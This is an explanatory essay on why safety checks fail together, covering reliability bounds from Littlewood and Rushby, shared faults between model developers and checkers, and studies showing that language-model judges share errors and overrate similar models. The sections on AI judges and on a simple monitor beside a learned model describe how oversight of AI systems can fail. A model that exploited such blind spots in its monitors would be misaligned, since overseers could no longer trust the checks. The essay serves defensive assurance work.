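Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two systems that may fail on the same input. Applied to checks, it is:

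P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the chances that each check misses a particular fault, and the covariance measures how much the two checks tend to miss the same faults. In the example it is 0.0064, the difference between 1.64% and 1%.

Each additional check of the same kind helps less than the one before. A third check would reduce the share of missed faults to 0.29%, compared with 0.1% if the checks failed independently. By then almost all the remaining faults are hard, and each new check misses about 18% of them.

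Two different kinds of check can miss fewer faults together than they would if they failed independently. Suppose check B misses 18% of the faults that are easy for check A but only 2% of those that are hard for it. Each check still misses 10% of faults overall, but only 0.36% get past both. A team should therefore choose a second check that does well where the first is weak, even if another check has a better average. For example, a formal verifier can find a violation in a narrow range of inputs that random tests would almost never reach. A trial in the real environment can reveal harm that the written property doesn't cover.

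### When one check might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified without measuring the covariance. Their example comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might be. For such a pair:

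P(both fail when needed) ≤ pA × pB

Here pA is the probability that the main system fails on a random occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The other number, pB, is the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If the backup is perfect, the two systems cannot fail together.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main system does.
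3. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It is the same on every occasion, so it gives no information about whether the main system will fail on this one.

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the chance of joint failure is at most 1 in 100,000.

The same reasoning shows why a proof can complement a test better than a second test does. A sound proof covers every input, including the hard ones that tests can miss. Suppose a test suite misses 10% of faults, and there is a 1% chance that the proof is defective. At most 0.1% of faults should then get past both. If the team instead adds a second test suite that misses 1% of faults, up to 1% could get past both, because the old suite might miss all the same faults. The team can claim a lower figure only if it knows how the misses overlap.

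The calculation needs several assumptions:

- **The 1% includes every way the proof could be worthless.** Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof does not make a system perfect, because the specification may be wrong.
- **The tests miss no more faults when the proof is defective.** This fails if one misunderstanding affects both.
- **The assessor's doubts about the two are unrelated.** If many test failures suggest that the developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor should trust the proof less too.

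Littlewood and Rushby allow for common causes by adding a term, C, for the probability that something shared defeats both systems:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

In their nuclear example, C is 1 in 100,000, which doubles the total to about 2 in 100,000. The effect is much larger in the example of the tests and the proof, where adding a 1% chance that both rely on a wrong property raises the chance of missing a fault from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

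An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a common cause can make separate checks fail together. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A computer had calculated the right commands for the pumps but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the requirements made the aircraft's warning computer ignore the device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, so the crew did not get the warning when they needed it.

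The original bound, which covers two systems in operation, may also help when a learned model too large to verify runs beside a simple monitor with proven properties. The monitor must be able to make the system safe by itself, and it may sometimes stop the system unnecessarily.

### When a second line of evidence adds little

Assessors often have to judge how much confidence two successful checks justify. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an expert who wants to know whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The expert knows that the system has completed a long series of tests without a failure and has passed formal verification. The verification could mislead the expert if the specification is wrong, and the tests could do so if the program that judges their results is wrong.

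The table gives the expert's remaining doubt about the claim in three examples, each with different starting beliefs.

| Effect of combining the evidence | Verification alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large gain | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| A small gain over tests alone | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| A loss compared with tests alone | 3.4% | 0.04% | 3.3% |

Even in the best of these examples, the remaining doubt is about three times the 1.4% the expert would get by multiplying 12% by 12%.

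In the last example, a successful verification makes the expert less confident. The expert initially believes that fewer than 1 in 100 such systems are perfect, and that an imperfect system would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. A pass is therefore surprising. In the model, any system passes against a wrong specification, so the pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the verification. The expert also believes that if the specification is wrong, the program that judges the tests is probably wrong too, so the test results now count for less.

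Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these starting beliefs seem unrealistic, and they don't know how often real experts would face this problem. Still, if a model easily passes a check that everyone expected it to fail, the team should look for an error in the property, such as an empty input range, before counting the pass as evidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that using several diverse arguments might improve confidence in claims about the most advanced models. How much this would help depends on the doubts they share.

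### What developers and checkers of learned models share

Even an outside laboratory may use the developer's requirements, data and software. The table lists faults that this can hide.

| What they share | A fault that both could miss | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The limit is 0.6 when it should be 0.06 | Someone else derives the requirement from the possible harm, and the team compares the two versions |
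| Data source | Every image comes from cars that drove only in daylight | The checker collects new data in other conditions |
| Labels | All the annotators followed the same mistaken instruction | Other people label a sample again, using instructions written from scratch |
| Libraries | One function resizes images wrongly in both training and testing | The checker uses different code, or confirms a proof certificate |
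| Pretrained model | The product and the model that judges it learned the same misconception | People judge a sample, or the checker uses a judge with a different origin |

Splitting a dataset into training and test sets leaves the labelling mistakes in both, and even a proof can depend on the labels. If someone labels a picture of a dog as a cat, a valid robustness proof can show that the network gives the wrong answer, "cat", for every small change to the picture.

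### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, as Keeta does in its customer-service pipeline. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that much of the overlap in the models' errors remains even when they come from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

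These shared errors distort the scores that models give each other, because a judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B 41% when both took the questions in multiple-choice form.

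A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

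Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong on about 9% of items. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

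Newer kinds of judge may not make checks much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The two kinds made mistakes in the same places, even when the researchers used the companies' higher-tier models. The causes could include shared training, literal reading of the instructions, and conventions the instructions left out, but the data were not enough to tell these apart.

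### What to separate first

A shared item does the most harm if it is likely to be wrong and an error in it would make every check give a wrong result. The property should usually be reviewed first, because people write it by hand and both tests and proofs depend on it. In the example of the tests and the proof, the chance of missing a fault was about 1.1%, almost all of it from the chance that the property was wrong. A review that halves the chance of a wrong property cuts the total to about 0.6%. Halving the number of faults that the tests miss cuts it only to about 1.05%.

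Data and labels come next, since errors in them can affect both the model and its test results. After that, the team should add a different kind of check before adding more of the same kind.

When the checker is a language model, changing the model helps more than rewording its instructions. The best evidence comes from code generation. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected under independence. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt style.

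Models from different companies still share many errors, so having people read a sample is probably a bigger change than adding another model. Switching libraries may matter less than any of these steps, but it is often easy enough to do early.

### Measuring the overlap

An assessor can measure how much two checks overlap in what they miss by planting known faults and recording which ones each check fails to catch. The faults can include wrong labels on a group of training records, missing examples of one situation, an error in the code that prepares the inputs, or a property with the wrong limit. Someone outside both teams should plant the faults and keep the list. The test should also include models without planted faults, because otherwise a check that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

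Suppose the assessor plants 200 faults and gets these results:

| | Separate check finds the fault | Separate check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests find the fault | 148 | 12 |
| Developers' tests miss it | 22 | 18 |

The developers' tests missed 40 faults and the separate check missed 30. Nogueira and colleagues use a formula for the number of shared failures expected under independence, which works here too:

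expected joint misses = 40 × 30 / 200 = 6

The separate check missed 18 of the 40 faults that had got past the developers. That is six standard deviations more than expected if the two checks failed independently, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The separate check missed 15% of all the faults but 45% of those 40. The assessor should report the 45%, because developers normally fix the faults that their own tests find. With a sample of only 40 faults, the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 60%.

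The formula treats all faults as equally hard to find, so a high number of joint misses may come from hard faults as well as from shared data or software. The risk is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. To find the cause, the assessor can compare results for each kind of fault, then change one shared item and repeat the test. For example, if joint misses fall sharply when the checker uses new labels, the old labels probably caused some of them.

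Planted faults may make the checks look more independent than they are. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may remove unusual faults and leave the ones that many people overlook. Whoever plants the faults may overlook the same possibilities as the developers. The assessor should therefore add real faults found after release and record which checks missed each one.

This method cannot show that joint misses are extremely rare. If both checks together found all 200 planted faults, the assessor could be 95% confident only that the checks would jointly miss fewer than about 1.5% of similar faults. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.
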